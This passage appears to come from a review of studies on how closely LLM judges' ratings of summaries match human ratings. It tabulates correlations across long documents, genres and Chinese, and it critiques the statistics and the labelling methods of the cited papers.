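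A second table in the paper gives different values for the same model, -0.12 and 0.52. The table below shows these values and the results for the other judges and for SummaC, an older metric that checks whether the document supports each sentence of the summary.

| Judge or metric | SummEval, accuracy | arXiv, accuracy | Reports, accuracy | arXiv, coverage | Reports, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
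| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | -0.12 | 0.52 | 0.48 | -0.06 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.26 | -0.31 |
| Linkbricks-V6-32B | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.15 | -0.14 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| SummaC (trained version) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

The largest judge rated the accuracy of government report summaries about as well as it did on SummEval, and much better than SummaC did, so the results do not show a general failure on long texts. Every judge did badly on coverage of the same reports, but the judges were told to rate how well the summary covered the document's important content, while the experts had marked whether each summary sentence was relevant. A summary of three highly relevant sentences can get a perfect score from the experts even if it leaves out most of the report.

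The older metrics also benefit from selection, because Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues compare the judges with the best of 20 older-metric scores, chosen separately for each dataset and quality. If 20 independent metrics were unrelated to the human ratings, the highest tau among them would still average about 0.4 over 12 systems. SummaC's 0.58 for coverage of the government reports is therefore less impressive than it looks, especially since the same metric had only 0.09 for coverage of the arXiv papers.

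The documents are also shorter than the paper claims. It reports about 27,000 words per document for both sets, but it also reports an average of 343 words for SummEval summaries, while the CNN/DailyMail systems in RoSE averaged 56 to 78 words. The paper's figures are almost certainly character counts, which would make the documents about 4,500 words long. These results don't show whether judges can cope with book-length texts.

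Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect agreement on patents, with a tau of up to 1.00. They describe six systems, but the tau values they print are consistent with only five. Five systems are too few to support a claim about patents in general.

### Other genres and Chinese

In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) cover six kinds of text: news, government reports, medical papers, booking dialogues, meetings and interviews. They took 25 documents of each kind, translated all 150 into Chinese, and collected 1,200 summaries in English and 1,050 in Chinese from eight systems, most of them modern LLMs.

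Three percentages replace ratings from 1 to 5. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's sentences without factual errors. Completeness is the share of the document's key facts that the summary contains, and conciseness is the share of its sentences that contain at least one key fact. For each language, the table shows Pearson's r between the judges' percentages and the human ones across all summaries.

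| Judge | English: faithful | English: complete | English: concise | Chinese: faithful | Chinese: complete | Chinese: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Most of these values are higher than the usual SummEval results, but one very weak system may explain much of the difference. The older model mT5 had an average faithfulness of 12% in English, while the other seven systems had between 78% and 89%. If the scores within each system's output had a standard deviation of 30 points, a judge that could only tell mT5's summaries from the other systems' would have an r of about 0.63, as high as those of the judges in the table.

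The same problem affects the comparison between languages. Averaged over the four judges, r for faithfulness falls from 0.61 in English to 0.52 in Chinese. But mT5 was less of an outlier in Chinese, at 25% compared with about 80% for the others. By the same calculation, r for the judge that only recognised mT5 would fall from 0.63 to 0.53. The drop may therefore have little to do with how well the judges handle Chinese. Correlations calculated without mT5 would show whether that is the case.

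The human labels also depended partly on LLMs. GPT-4o proposed the key facts, then checked them along with Claude and Llama. For faithfulness, three copies of Llama argued for and against each sentence and suggested a label to the workers. People often defer to such suggestions. In an earlier dataset where workers saw a single model's verdict, 95% of their mistakes matched that verdict. Min and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing workers both sides of the argument. Two experts agreed with 93% of the resulting labels, compared with 80% for the earlier dataset. Llama gained no apparent advantage from its part in the labelling, since it had the lowest correlation on faithfulness in both languages.

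The Chinese ratings are an even less direct test. The source documents were originally in English, and the workers read the Chinese summaries in English translations made by GPT-4o and checked by native speakers. The study therefore shows little about Chinese journalism or about what Chinese readers think of a summary. The agreement figures in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* combine all its languages, so they don't show the agreement for Chinese alone.

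Agreement also varied between the six kinds of text. Based on the published stability scores, the standard deviations of each judge's correlations work out to 13% to 17% of the mean in English and 17% to 33% in Chinese. GPT-4o's correlations in English averaged 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Human raters also agreed with each other less on some genres, with an alpha for faithfulness of 0.67 on news but 0.46 on medical papers.

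*References Matter* covers twelve genres, but it tests only reference-based metrics. Three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents from a dataset called GUMSum, using SummEval's four aspects. The metrics correlated less with these ratings than with SummEval's, and often hardly at all. This may be due to a narrow range of quality rather than the change of genre, since the GUMSum summaries came from four modern LLMs whose average ratings were all between 4.07 and 4.82. Such a narrow range would also lower an LLM judge's correlation, so a poor result on a new genre is hard to interpret without checking how much the summaries differ in quality.

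Similarity between the summarisers may also explain the weak results on Reddit posts. The summaries in the TLDR dataset came from eight versions of a summariser trained by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT chose the summary people preferred in 61.8% of pairs, compared with 61.5% for the best older metric. On accuracy, the three judges in *LLM-ReSum* had taus of 0.20 to 0.35, below the 0.38 for a version of BARTScore. These results give no clear reason to prefer an LLM judge for these posts.

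### Tasks other than summarisation

The broadest study, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* by Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), compares LLM judges with people on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 language tasks. A collection this broad can show whether a judge's reliability depends on the task. But the tasks require different kinds of judgement, so an average over all 20 would not be comparable with the 0.514 correlation on SummEval.

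How LLM judges compare with each other can change with the task. Liu and colleagues also ran G-Eval on Topical-Chat, a dialogue dataset in which people had rated replies for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and use of the supplied facts. GPT-4's mean rho was 0.588 and GPT-3.5's was 0.585, although GPT-3.5 had trailed by 0.11 on SummEval. UniEval's rho was much lower, at 0.417, but its Pearson's r was 0.552, close to GPT-4's 0.575. A team choosing a judge for dialogue could have used the cheaper GPT model with almost no loss of agreement with human raters.
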